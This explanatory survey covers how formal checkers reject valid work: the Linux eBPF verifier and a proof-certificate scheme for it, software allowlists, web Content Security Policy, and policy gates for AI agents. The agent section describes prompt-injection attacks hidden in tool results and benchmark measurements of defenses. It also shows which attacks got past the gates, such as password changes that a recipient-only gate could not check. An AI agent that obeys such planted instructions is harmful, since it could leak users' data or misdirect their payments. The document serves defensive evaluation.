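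The verifier also steps through simple loops one pass at a time. According to the LWN article *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, it can therefore reach its instruction limit on programs that a better method would handle. The limit is a million instructions, and a loop of 20 instructions that repeats 60,000 times comes to 1.2 million. With a suitable invariant, a verifier could decide whether the loop is safe by examining a single pass.

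### How 800 bytes become 1,600

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program records two stack traces (lists of the currently active functions), one for an application and one for the kernel, in the same 800-byte buffer. The first write can use up to 800 bytes, and the second starts where the first ended and can use only the remaining space.

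| Bytes used by the first write | Second write starts at byte | Space left | Second write ends by byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Verifier's worst case | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |

The program never goes past byte 800, but the verifier rejects it. The verifier stores separate ranges for the starting point and the length, each 0 to 800, and adds the two maximums to get 1,600. That total is impossible, because the first write would have to both fill the whole buffer and write nothing. The verifier can't rule it out because it can't record that the starting point and the length always add up to 800.

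The programmer can get around the rejection by enlarging the buffer to 1,600 bytes, which would fit the worst case, but half the memory would never be used. Another option is to reserve 400 bytes for each trace, but then a 600-byte application trace would lose its last 200 bytes even when the kernel trace needs only 100. Either way, the final program passes the verifier, so a count of rejected programs would not include it, but users get a slightly worse program than the one the programmer first wrote.

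### Requesting a proof when the check fails

In November 2025, Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a change to Linux called the eBPF Certificate Framework, which moves the difficult part of the search out of the kernel. The ordinary verifier still runs first. If one of its checks fails, the kernel pauses, goes back over the instructions that affect the value being checked, and records exact formulas for them instead of ranges. It then combines these formulas into a condition that describes the suspected error. For the buffer, the condition is that the first write uses 0 to 800 bytes and the second ends beyond byte 800.

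The kernel sends this condition to a solver outside the kernel, which tries to prove the condition impossible. If the solver returns a proof and a checker in the kernel finds every step valid, the verifier continues with the corrected information. The kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 in the solver.

The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The others show that the starting point and the length add up to 800, so the error condition would require 800 to be greater than 800.

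Even an obvious fact can need a long proof. In an example from Sun, one branch of a program runs only if a certain value equals −136. The program computes this value by taking either 0 or −1, depending on the sign of another number, and keeping only the bits it shares with −134. The result is always 0 or −134, so the branch never runs. But the verifier treats the bits as independent, so it includes −136 among the possible results. It then analyzes the branch, finds an error there and rejects the program. The solver's proof that the branch never runs has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

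With the framework, 403 of 512 programs (79%) that the verifier had rejected passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes. The kernel checked the largest in about three seconds and most of the others far faster. In tests on the same collection of programs, Cai and colleagues measured times of 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the certificates.

The programs came from real projects, such as the networking software Calico and Cilium, but Sun found the rejections by compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings. Sun acknowledged in a later message that many of the cases are similar for this reason, so the 79% is not an estimate for all the safe programs that Linux rejects. The full collection contained 1,588 files, which Sun reduced to 512 by removing those that led the verifier through the same analysis. When Cai and colleagues loaded all 1,588, the kernel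 accepted 1,226, or 77%, so removing the duplicates made little difference.

Two of Sun's cases show how small a gap in the verifier's records can lead it to reject a safe program. A program from the monitoring project Inspektor Gadget checks that a number is at most 499 before using it as a position in a block of 501 bytes, but it tests a copy of the number. The verifier records the limit only for the copy, so it later treats the original as possibly as high as 511 and rejects the program. A Calico program sets up an address correctly exactly when a certain value is 6, and later reads from the address only if the value is 6. The verifier records possible values as a range, which can't leave out a single number in the middle, so it can't record that the value is not 6. It therefore analyzes an impossible path in which the value is first not 6 and then 6.

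### Whether Linux has adopted the framework

By November 2026, Linux apparently still did not include the framework. Alexei Starovoitov, one of the maintainers, had responded to the proposal within ten days, but only with questions about the test programs and the verifier's gaps. He called his response "not a review yet". The August 2026 summary of changes for Linux 7.3, in the kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026), listed no proof checker. Cai and colleagues had to add Sun's patches to the kernel themselves for their tests.

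Other researchers are working on similar designs. Wu, Feng and colleagues built VEP, a set of tools in which programmers add annotations that help prove the program correct, and a small checker verifies the result. Fink and colleagues want the certificate to cover the whole program, including its loop invariants, so that the kernel doesn't have to search at all. Their prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and in a talk proposal for a Linux conference in October 2026, they were still asking kernel developers whether the approach was useful and technically plausible. They also have to define a safety policy that keeps up with every change to eBPF.

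Meanwhile, kernel developers improve the verifier bit by bit. For example, Shachnai and colleagues noticed that when a program multiplied negative numbers, the verifier discarded all its information about the possible results. Linux now includes their more precise rule. Sun argues that such additions make the verifier ever more complicated, whereas a proof checker's rules are independent, so developers can understand each one separately. But the first set of patches for Sun's framework also adds more than 2,000 lines to Linux, most of them in the verifier itself, and three more sets were to follow.

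### What rejections cost developers

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, started from 936 reports from the website Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. In 191 of these, the fix was a change to the program's source code, and the researchers counted them as program bugs. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the fix was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

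The true share of false rejections could be higher or lower than 19%. A developer who rewrites a safe program to satisfy the verifier also changes the source code, so some of the 191 "bugs" may have been false rejections. The kernel's tests also include programs that developers made unsafe on purpose, which raises the bug count. The 19% is not a false rejection rate as used so far, because nobody counted the safe programs that the verifier accepted.

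One case from Stack Overflow shows why developers find these rejections hard to fix. The program locates a header in a network packet, confirms that the header lies within the packet, and reads a port number from it. The compiler had combined the code for two types of packets in a way that meant the verifier no longer treated the header's address as an address. The verifier therefore rejected the line that reads the port number, with an error message that the program was using a plain number as an address. The source code does not do this, and the fix was to make the compiler translate it differently. The same message appeared in 28 of the 235 rejections, with nine different causes.

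According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025), the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi, who redesigned the error messages for Linux 7.3, wrote that even experts can spend a lot of time finding out why a program failed and may have to read the verifier's source code. For common types of errors, the new messages show which rule the program broke and where, what led to the failure, and how the programmer might fix it. The verifier accepts no more programs than before, but each rejection should take less time to resolve.

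Zheng and colleagues tested how much AI models benefit from better error messages when repairing rejected programs. They gave the models 75 programs, with either the verifier's original output or a report from their own tool, which shows where the program lost the fact that the verifier needed. With one attempt each, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 programs using the original output and 38 using the report. A second attempt with the original output raised the 22 only to 30, so the report helped this model more than another attempt did. For GLM 5.2, the strongest model in the test, the second attempt helped more. The researchers did not test the leading models of 2026, which would probably do better.

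Solleza and colleagues want to prevent rejections by designing small programming languages in which every valid program passes. A language's designers would write a minimal eBPF program for each basic operation, such as reading a value and sending it out of the kernel, and test it with the verifier in advance. Everything else could run outside the kernel, where the verifier's rules don't apply. Users could then run every valid program, but programs that do most of their work outside the kernel would usually be slower, so the designers would have to move work back into the kernel wherever the verifier allows it.

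*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) describes a less careful way around the verifier, in which developers add helper functions to the kernel that do what the verifier wouldn't let an eBPF program do itself. The verifier doesn't check the code inside these functions, so they bypass its guarantees. *Rex*, a 2025 project, instead relies on a safe programming language and some run-time checks.

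### Bugs in the proof checker

The framework's safety depends on its checker, but when Cai and colleagues tried to prove it correct, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them, some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and some certificates could make it access memory incorrectly. The researchers showed that an attacker could exploit such bugs to get unsafe programs into the kernel.

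Sun had tested the checker on real proofs with software that detects memory errors, and the software found none. But the solver that produced those proofs wasn't designed to exploit flaws in the checker, so the proofs were unlikely to expose any. In the certificates for the framework's own test programs, 7.2% of the steps were of a kind the checker never checked, including one of the 33 steps for the buffer.

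Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that it accepts a certificate only if the error condition is impossible. They also proved that Keel handles memory correctly and that its running time is at most proportional to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a small malicious certificate. Keel rejected the forged certificates that the original checker had accepted.

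Keel, the stricter checker, accepted the same 1,226 files as the original, so users lost no programs and the framework's success did not depend on the bugs. In a separate test on stored certificates, Keel accepted everything the original had accepted, plus 16 valid certificates that the original had rejected because it couldn't evaluate certain operations. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall.

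The proofs about Keel don't cover the part of the verifier that formulates the error condition. If that part leaves out a possible error, Keel can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. The compiler that translates Keel for the kernel also has to be correct. This is a real risk, since Shachnai and colleagues report that attackers have had many verifier bugs to exploit in recent years.

### Programs that pass and still do harm

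Even a perfect checker guarantees only the property in the specification. For eBPF, the specification mainly requires that programs use memory safely and eventually stop. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found ten open-source programs that meet this standard but leak data. Their records can contain fragments of earlier data, in some cases including file paths that reveal which users were active.

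Dasu and colleagues describe six types of errors that the verifier lets through. In one case, a program was supposed to pass network packets on, and it returned the number 2 to do so. That number means "pass the packet on" in one part of Linux but "drop the packet" in the part where the program ran, so the program silently discarded packets while following every memory rule. Such errors would remain even if the verifier had no bugs, because it examines bytes and addresses and has no information about what the programmer intended.

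To prevent many of these errors, Dasu and colleagues translate eBPF programs into Rust, a language whose compiler performs stricter checks. An AI model writes the translation, and a solver tries to prove that it behaves like the original except where the original's errors occur. This worked for 96 of 102 programs. For the other six, the analysis exceeded its limits before covering the whole program, so their translations may be correct but lack a complete proof.

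The kernel could prevent some of the leaks by enforcing a broader safety property, such as requiring a proof that a program has filled in every byte it sends out. Linux already forbids programs from reading certain memory they haven't filled, but it exempts privileged monitoring programs. Without this exemption, the verifier would stop some leaks but would also reject programs whose leftover bytes are harmless.

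## Software allowlists

An allowlist is much easier to satisfy than the Linux verifier, because a program needs only someone's approval, not a proof. Approval can take minutes, so an organization could in principle allow any useful program soon after the list blocks it. But software changes faster than people approve it, and many organizations have loosened or abandoned their lists.

### What a list entry certifies

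An allowlist entry can identify a program in several ways. The strictest is by cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if any byte changes. A publisher rule allows any file with a particular company's digital signature, and a path rule allows any file in a particular folder. Some products also allow whatever a trusted installer puts on the computer.

A computer can check an allowlist entry mechanically, so the entry is a weak kind of certificate. A matching hash shows that this is the file someone approved, but not that the file is safe or that the person who approved it looked at anything but its name. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against building the first list by scanning a computer that people have already used, because the scan could put malware on the list, and a correctly working hash check would then let it run.

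The table compares the main types of rule. It draws on Sedgewick and colleagues and on Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*. Microsoft now calls this tool App Control for Business.

| The rule accepts | Someone must update the list | The rule also lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A file with a listed hash | After every change to the file | Old versions with known flaws, until someone removes their hashes |
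| A named file from a listed publisher, from a minimum version up | When the publisher adds a file or changes its signing certificate | Whatever the publisher puts into later versions |
| Any file from a listed publisher | When the organization adds a publisher or a publisher changes its certificate | All the publisher's other programs, and old versions with known flaws |
| Any file in a listed folder | When programs move to a new folder | Anything that someone with access puts in the folder |

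*Implementing application control* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on allowlists, accepts hash rules, publisher rules that also name the product, and path rules for folders that ordinary users can't change. It rejects rules based on file names alone, because anyone can rename a file.

Hash rules take by far the most work. Suppose an organization uses 200 programs, each updated once a month. It would have to approve 2,400 updates a year, or almost ten every working day, and a single update can contain dozens of files with their own hashes. If approval takes a day and the programs update themselves without waiting for it, each program is unusable for 12 days a year. Publisher rules would let nearly all these updates run immediately, but nobody in the organization would have reviewed them first.

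Organizations can combine publisher rules and hash rules. Microsoft describes a department whose servers run signed software from a few suppliers and one unsigned program written in-house. The administrator uses publisher rules for the suppliers' software and a hash rule for the in-house program. This works well because the in-house program rarely changes.

### Which useful software gets blocked

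The in-house program in Microsoft's example would be much harder to approve if it changed every day. Programmers create a new file each time they compile their code, so under strict hash rules, someone who compiles 50 times a day would need 50 approvals. Programs that update themselves cause similar trouble, as do installers that generate files and run them immediately.

According to Sedgewick and colleagues, some allowlisting products can only permit or block a whole class of scripts, usually by blocking the program that runs them. An analyst with one harmless script then either can't run it or needs the organization to permit every script in that language.

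Some of these refusals also make the computer less safe. A security patch changes a program's file, so a hash rule may block the patched version as unknown software. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest that an allowlisting product may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security updates.

How much useful work an allowlist prevents depends on what people use the device for. A public kiosk that only needs a web browser loses nothing. People often choose new phone apps, so Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlists impractical for most phones that their users control. Industrial control systems run few programs, which makes the list short, but blocking one that the equipment needs could stop it.

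Windows also has a simpler feature for individual users, Smart App Control, which blocks unsigned apps unless it can establish that they are trustworthy. Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Windows turns the feature off if it detects a developer or another user whose legitimate work the feature would often interrupt. The users who would have lost the most useful software can therefore still run all of it, but without the feature's protection.

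### Why nobody knows the false rejection rate

Organizations have used allowlists for many years, but there are few published measurements of how many legitimate programs they block. *Application Whitelisting (AWL)*, a planning guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports "fewer successful AWL implementations than horror stories or failed attempts" but doesn't count either. It also gives no figures for false rejections. Where the most disruption is expected, the guide rates them "low to moderate" after the initial trial and says the rate can fall to low as staff refine the rules.

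Other evidence of failure is anecdotal. Microsoft wrote in 2017 that many customers struggled to introduce application control because their business needed more freedom or because staff resisted central control. One university IT department with licenses for 300 computers got its allowlist working on only about 70.

Some trials of allowlists have also gone well. In 2012, Gates, Li and colleagues had 38 people run CodeShield, a personal allowlist that prompts its user for decisions, on their own laptops for six weeks, and concluded that the design was usable and promising. A journalist who tried Microsoft's older tool, AppLocker, on a main work computer gave a similar verdict in eWeek's *Application Whitelisting Isn't Too Bad*. In both cases, people managed their own lists, which is much easier than managing one for thousands of colleagues.

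The largest reported success is Santa, an allowlisting tool for Macs that Google created in 2014. Its original developers later founded North Pole Security, which has maintained its own version since 2024. Google now directs users to the company. North Pole Security says Google used this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade "without breaking developer workflows". If so, even programmers can work under an allowlist. But the company sells software for managing Santa, and its claim includes no figures on blocked programs or requests for exceptions.

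Much of the raw data exists, since Santa stores a record of every unknown or denied program, according to Google's documentation. Someone would still have to judge which of those programs were legitimate, and the records would omit useful programs that employees never tried because they expected the list to block them.

### Trying out the list first

Most products have an audit mode, which lets everything run and only logs what the list would have blocked. Administrators can then add legitimate programs to the list before turning on blocking. Santa's default monitor mode is similar, but blocks explicitly prohibited programs. In its lockdown mode, only programs on the allowlist run.

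CISA recommends moving to full blocking in stages. At first the tool only produces alerts. Later it blocks unlisted programs unless users confirm that they want to run them. After that, only IT support can make exceptions, and in the last stage users have to go through a formal appeal. Each exception in the earlier stages shows administrators a rule they may need to add.

Rich Graves of Brandeis University advised other universities in 2017 to collect audit data from all users immediately and then enforce the allowlist department by department. Graves also warned them not to rely on help desk calls to find out what the list was blocking. Central logs also record blocks that nobody reports.

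An audit finds software that people use often but can easily miss the rest. If an accountant runs a program once a year, a month-long audit has about a one-in-twelve chance of recording it. The list also doesn't protect the organization during the audit. And if administrators add everything in the log without checking it, an entry shows only that someone once ran the program, not that anyone approved it.

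### Trusting installers and reputations

Administrators can avoid approving each file by trusting the system that distributes software to employees. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* explains that Windows tags every file the trusted installer writes, and App Control then lets the tagged files run. The organization regains the use of all the software that its IT department distributes, including updates, without having to list any of it.

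In exchange, the certificate is weaker, because the tag shows only how a file arrived. If the installer starts the new program at the end of the installation, Windows also tags every file that the program creates during its first run, including files nobody meant to approve. Microsoft therefore warns that trusted installers don't offer the same guarantees as explicit rules. Self-updating programs also remain a problem, because when they replace their own files, the new ones lack the tag and Windows may block them.

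Reputation services are meant for organizations where employees find their own software. If no rule or tag determines whether a file may run, App Control can send the file's hash and signature details to Microsoft's Intelligent Security Graph. This service uses machine learning to classify files as known good, known bad or unknown, and App Control allows only the known good ones to run. This is a hybrid design in which the reputation service is the monitor.

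Microsoft offers this option to reduce help desk calls, and it probably works well for popular programs. But a reputation is a prediction, so it can be wrong. It can also change as new data comes in, and a program that used to run may then be blocked. Microsoft therefore advises organizations to write explicit rules for any program their business depends on.

A reputation service is little help with the software that allowlists block most often. A program that a laboratory wrote for its own instrument has no users elsewhere, so it probably has no reputation. The service can't classify it as known good, and App Control still blocks it.

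Australia's guidance shows how hard this compromise is to avoid. The Australian Signals Directorate states that checking a program's reputation in the cloud does not count as application control. Yet its 2022 example for small businesses permits programs that Microsoft's service rates as reputable. The agency chose this method partly because it is easy to apply and maintain. A small business without IT staff could hardly maintain anything stricter, and might otherwise have no allowlist.

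### Letting colleagues vote

An organization can also let its employees approve software. North Pole Security's management software for Santa lets a program be approved by the user, designated approvers or a vote among colleagues, and the company says approval takes minutes. Employees may know what a program is for and why a colleague needs it, information that a reputation service lacks.

How much certainty the organization gives up depends on how it counts the votes. Suppose a program needs five votes in favor, and a malicious program that looks useful fools one employee in five. The chance that five particular employees are all fooled is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if 25 employees see the program and objections are ignored, the chance that at least five approve it is about 58%. The rule is much safer if a single objection sends the program to a specialist.

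Voting also favors popular software. If only one person in the company uses a program, it won't get five votes unless colleagues vouch for something they have never tried. A designated approver is more useful than a vote for rare programs.

Santa also lets an administrator mark a compiler as trusted, and then automatically approves the programs it produces for six months. This removes the need for 50 approvals a day, but the organization now trusts whatever source code its programmers compile. Administrators can also lift the lockdown for one user for a limited time, after which it returns automatically.

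The automatic return matters because exceptions tend to outlast their purpose. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied a related problem in detection rules, which raise an alarm when a computer does something suspicious. Maintainers try to prevent false alarms by adding exclusions, which accumulate. One exclusion covers the whole Program Files folder, where Windows keeps most installed programs. A note beside it tells users to replace the folder with the specific applications they need to exclude, but the exclusion had not changed in three and a half years. Exceptions to an allowlist probably last too, since mistakes that permit too much tend to go unnoticed.

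### Content Security Policy on the web

Websites provide better data on loosened lists because anyone can read their lists. A web page often runs scripts from several other sites, such as those of advertisers and payment services. If an attacker inserts a script into the page, the browser will normally run that too. Content Security Policy lets the site's owner send the browser a list of approved sources, and the browser refuses scripts from anywhere else.

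A strict policy also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because the browser can't distinguish the owner's scripts from an attacker's. Many sites depend on inline scripts, so turning on the policy can break menus, forms and visitor statistics. The owner can rewrite the pages, or add a setting that permits all inline scripts but removes most of the protection.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) examined the Content Security Policies of about 1.68 million hosts (individual web addresses such as shop.example.com). More than four in five of the policies meant to restrict scripts permitted inline ones, and many of the allowlists approved sites too broad to trust as a whole. Overall, 94.68% of the policies meant to restrict scripts were ineffective, and 99.34% of the hosts gained no protection against inserted scripts, leaving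 only about 11,000 hosts with a policy that helped.

Most of these sites must have lost few useful scripts, because their policies blocked so little. A low false rejection rate would therefore not show that these lists worked well unless someone also measured how many harmful scripts they blocked.

Website owners also had an audit mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything, but strict policies were still hard to write. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used archived web pages to follow 10,000 popular sites over several years, and documented operators' long struggle to restrict scripts without breaking their sites. Many of the site operators surveyed for the paper had tried Content Security Policy, found it too complex and given up.

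Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead of whole sites. Each time the server sends a page, it attaches a new random number to every approved script, and the browser runs only scripts with the right number. An attacker can't predict the number, so the site's owner can keep inline scripts without permitting all of them. The researchers also proposed letting an approved script load other scripts, because advertisements and payment forms often need to. These services can then work without a long list of approved sites, but the owner has to trust whatever the approved script loads, as with a trusted installer.

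## AI agents under formal rules: tasks completed and tasks lost

An allowlist approves whole programs, but an AI agent can do harm with an approved program. It can use the same e-mail tool to send a meeting invitation or leak a confidential file. Researchers have therefore built gates that check each tool call an agent makes, including its arguments and the events that led up to it, against formal rules. They have also counted how many ordinary tasks agents still complete with these gates in place, which hardly anyone has done for company allowlists.

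### What the gate checks

To complete a task, an agent's language model often has to read messages, documents and web pages written by other people, and some may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. The model can mistake these instructions for a request from its user, and the gate doesn't rely on the model to detect them.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE, which records every message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. When the agent proposes a call, FORGE derives everything that follows from the rules and the recorded facts. It blocks the call if "deny this call" follows, and lets it run if only "allow this call" follows. If neither follows, the operator's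 chosen default applies.

A gate that refuses by default runs a call only if it can derive a permission, and that derivation serves as the certificate. The gate must find this proof itself, as the Linux verifier does. If the gate instead allows calls by default, it blocks only proven violations and so accepts calls that have no certificate.

Many real rule sets allow some actions by default and require evidence before allowing others. For example, the denial rule "deny a protected call that has no recorded approval" allows all unprotected calls but requires recorded approval for protected ones.

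Datalog evaluation always ends with a definite answer, so the gate never refuses a call because it failed to find a proof that exists. When it blocks useful behavior, the cause is either the rules or the recorded facts. The facts are deliberately pessimistic, because FORGE treats each message from the model as something that may depend on everything the model had received in the conversation.

### One e-mail under three rules

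Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor and e-mail the summary to Anna, a colleague whose address is in the request. Palumbo and colleagues describe three kinds of rules that would treat this e-mail differently.

The simplest rule blocks an e-mail only if the recipient is outside the company and both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced the e-mail. It allows the e-mail to Anna because that e-mail stays inside the company.

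Information-flow rules attach labels to data and pass them on to everything the data may have influenced. Palumbo and colleagues took their rules from FIDES, a 2025 design by Costa and colleagues. Once the agent reads the vendor's document, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the gate blocks every later consequential call, including the e-mail to Anna. The gate also blocks calls that would send confidential data to anyone not cleared to receive it.

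Provenance rules instead trace where each argument of the call came from. The user supplied Anna's address and asked for the e-mail, so the gate allows the call even though the agent has read untrusted text.

| E-mail | Simple blocking rule | Information-flow rules | Provenance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the company's own report, to Anna | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Summary of the vendor's document, to Anna | allowed | refused | allowed |
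| The same summary, to a contact address that appears only in the document, as the user asked | allowed | refused | refused |
| Confidential file, to an outside address that appears only in the document | refused | refused | refused |

In the third row, the provenance rules block an e-mail that the user wanted sent. The user asked the agent to e-mail the vendor's contact but left it to find the address, and the gate can't distinguish that address from one an attacker planted.

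For actions such as deleting a file, the provenance rules also require that the user asked for a deletion and authorized deleting that particular file. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the gate finds the largest file in the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. A separate function outside the logic determines whether the user's request, written in ordinary language, asks for a deletion, and the certificate is only as reliable as that result.

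### Results on 97 ordinary tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, contains 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Palumbo and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-4o attempt each task five times with each gate. In each of the five rounds, they also ran 949 attacked versions, in which the text returned by the tools contained hostile instructions. The table shows the results with AgentDojo's own defense, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

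| Gate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool allowlist | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

When there was no attack, the allowlist stopped the agent from completing about one in eight of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The provenance rules stopped it from completing one in four, and the information-flow rules three in five.

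The two rule sets stopped attacks about equally well, with attack success rates of 0.9% and 0.6%, a difference within the variation between rounds. Excluding attempts that the gate blocked but the benchmark still scored as successes, the rates were 0.2% and 0.3%. In all the remaining cases, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer, which the gate didn't catch because it checks only tool calls.

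On these attacks, the agent lost far more tasks under the information-flow rules than under the provenance rules, with no measurable extra protection. But the information-flow guarantee is simpler and doesn't depend on anyone anticipating how a user might describe a target. The provenance rules couldn't evaluate one such description, a user's criteria for a hotel's price and rating, so in three of the 4,745 attacked runs without AgentDojo's own defense, the agent booked the attacker's choice of hotel.

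The tool allowlist let agents complete the most tasks but offers the weakest guarantee. A language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use, so no formal rule determines the list. If a task needs the e-mail tool, the agent can send any e-mail to anyone.

### Why the two rule sets differ by 29 points

An agent that has to read a message before answering it will have an untrusted context by the time it replies. In the 485 runs without an attack, the gate blocked at least one call in 287 runs under the information-flow rules and in 151 under the provenance rules.

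Agents also recovered less often from refusals under the information-flow rules. They completed the task in 10 of those 287 runs, compared with 36 of the 151 under the provenance rules. An agent can sometimes satisfy a provenance rule by using an address from a trusted source. But under the information-flow rules, an agent that has read an untrusted document can't make its context trusted again, so its consequential calls will be refused however it rewords them.

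In runs where the gate refused nothing, the agents completed about 76% of tasks under the information-flow rules and 80% under the provenance rules, close to the 83.7% they completed without a gate. The gate had therefore refused something in nearly all the lost tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues obtained the 33.2% figure by using the rules from FIDES with AgentDojo's standard agent, which lacks the planner included in the full FIDES design. That planner can hide tool results from the model, which can keep the model's context trusted for longer, so the figure is not a score for FIDES as a whole.

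### When refusals raise the success rate

The same researchers found the opposite on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with four trials for each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Every agent had the company's written policy in its instructions. In half of the trials, a gate also enforced several dozen formal rules based on that policy.

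| Tasks | Single trials completed, no gate | Single trials completed, gate | All four trials completed, no gate | All four trials completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most, with its success rate on single airline trials rising from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini's rate fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, but this was probably due to chance, because the gate blocked anything in only 2 of its 50 airline tasks and Gemini did better on those two.

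The gate helped because breaking a rule usually also meant failing the task. In 22 cases, for example, an agent tried to add checked bags that the airline customer hadn't requested. If the booking had gone through, the final records would have been wrong and the benchmark would have counted a failure. The gate blocked the booking and returned the reason, so the agent could correct it and try again. The gate also often blocked actions that lacked the customer's confirmation, which the agent could then ask for.

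The share of runs that agents completed despite a refusal shows how different the two benchmarks are:

| Test | Runs with at least one refusal | Completed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, information-flow rules | 287 of 485 | 3% |
| AgentDojo, provenance rules | 151 of 485 | 24% |
| Airline | 68 of 600 | 76% |
| Retail | 131 of 1,368 | 82% |

The customer-service gate was also much less strict. It allowed any call that no rule prohibited, and it refused only 93 calls across all 600 airline trials. We can therefore infer little from its success about a gate that accepts only actions with certificates. But the result shows that requiring evidence does not have to reduce the number of tasks completed if the agent can obtain that evidence.

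Two smaller tests by Palumbo and colleagues support this. In a system that looks for links between drugs and health problems, the gate blocked 40 requests to a database because the agents hadn't obtained approval. The agents then obtained it from a supervising component and tried again, and all 15 of their final answers were correct. In a demonstration with a coding agent, the gate blocked the agent from publishing new code until a security scanner had passed it. The agent ran the scanner, fixed the security flaw it found, and published the code.

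### Payments to people who are not on the list

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested gates on AgentDojo's banking tasks with DeepSeek-chat as the agent. Yin ran each defense 576 times, combining 16 tasks with nine attack goals and four styles of attack. Every run included an attack, so the completion rates are comparable with the "under attack" column for GPT-4o, not with the results for undisturbed tasks.

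| Defense | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 4.3% |
| Rule-based gate | 79.7% | 0.5% |
| Tool allowlist | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The rule-based gate allowed transfers only to six account numbers that already appeared in the bank's records. In one of the 16 tasks, the user wants to pay a new landlord and refund a friend, and neither account is on the list. The 36 runs of this task can account for at most 6.3 of the 6.9 points lost under the gate. The benchmark's designers deliberately gave the landlord the same account number as the attacker in other tasks, so no fixed list can be right every time, and a gate also has to check who asked for the payment.

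With the same tool allowlist, GPT-4o still completed 69.5% of its tasks under attack. Yin attributes DeepSeek-chat's much lower rate, 25.0%, to the model itself. The defense depends on the model following instructions when it selects the tools, and DeepSeek-chat apparently did this badly. If the list lacks a tool that the task needs, the agent can't finish.

All three attacks that got past the rule-based gate were password changes. The gate checked recipients, and a password change has no recipient, so the gate had nothing to check and let the call through. The obvious remedy is to refuse high-risk calls that the gate can't check. Yin measured what this costs on AgentDojo's travel tasks, using 560 attacked runs for each version:

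| Gate on travel tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 76.4% |
| Original gate | 78.6% |
| Gate that covers more tools and types of recipient | 72.0% |
| The same, and refuses high-risk calls it can't check | 54.6% |
| Gate that covers more tools, and allows a call only if the user's request names the target | 66.6% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the default for calls without a checkable target, and the agent's result is 17 points lower in the fourth. This is the most direct measurement here of what an agent loses by refusing by default. It comes from a single round with one model, so the exact figure could differ elsewhere.

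The last row shows a problem with using the request as evidence. Before the test, Yin found that the request named the legitimate target in only 3 of the 20 travel tasks. People who ask an agent to find a good hotel don't know the hotel's name yet. A gate that requires the name in advance therefore blocks the choices the user wanted to delegate.

A gate can accept more actions by combining several sources of evidence. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that allow a destination if it appears in the user's request or the organization's directory. High-risk actions such as deletions also need a matching word in the request. When the researchers checked these rules against AgentDojo's reference solutions, the rules allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 tasks. Five of the other six were Slack tasks in which the agent had to invite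 someone whose address appeared only on a web page. In the sixth, the user asked to change a scheduled payment, but the wording didn't match the rule.

The same rules blocked 523 (88.9%) of the 588 attacks that the researchers could check in this way. Some of the others sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, which rules about destinations can't detect.

These figures come from replaying prepared solutions, without a live agent. They show that rules can accept a good way of doing nearly every task, but not that an agent will find it. Live agents take extra steps and make calls that the prepared solutions don't contain, so there are more actions the gate could refuse.

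### Results with newer models

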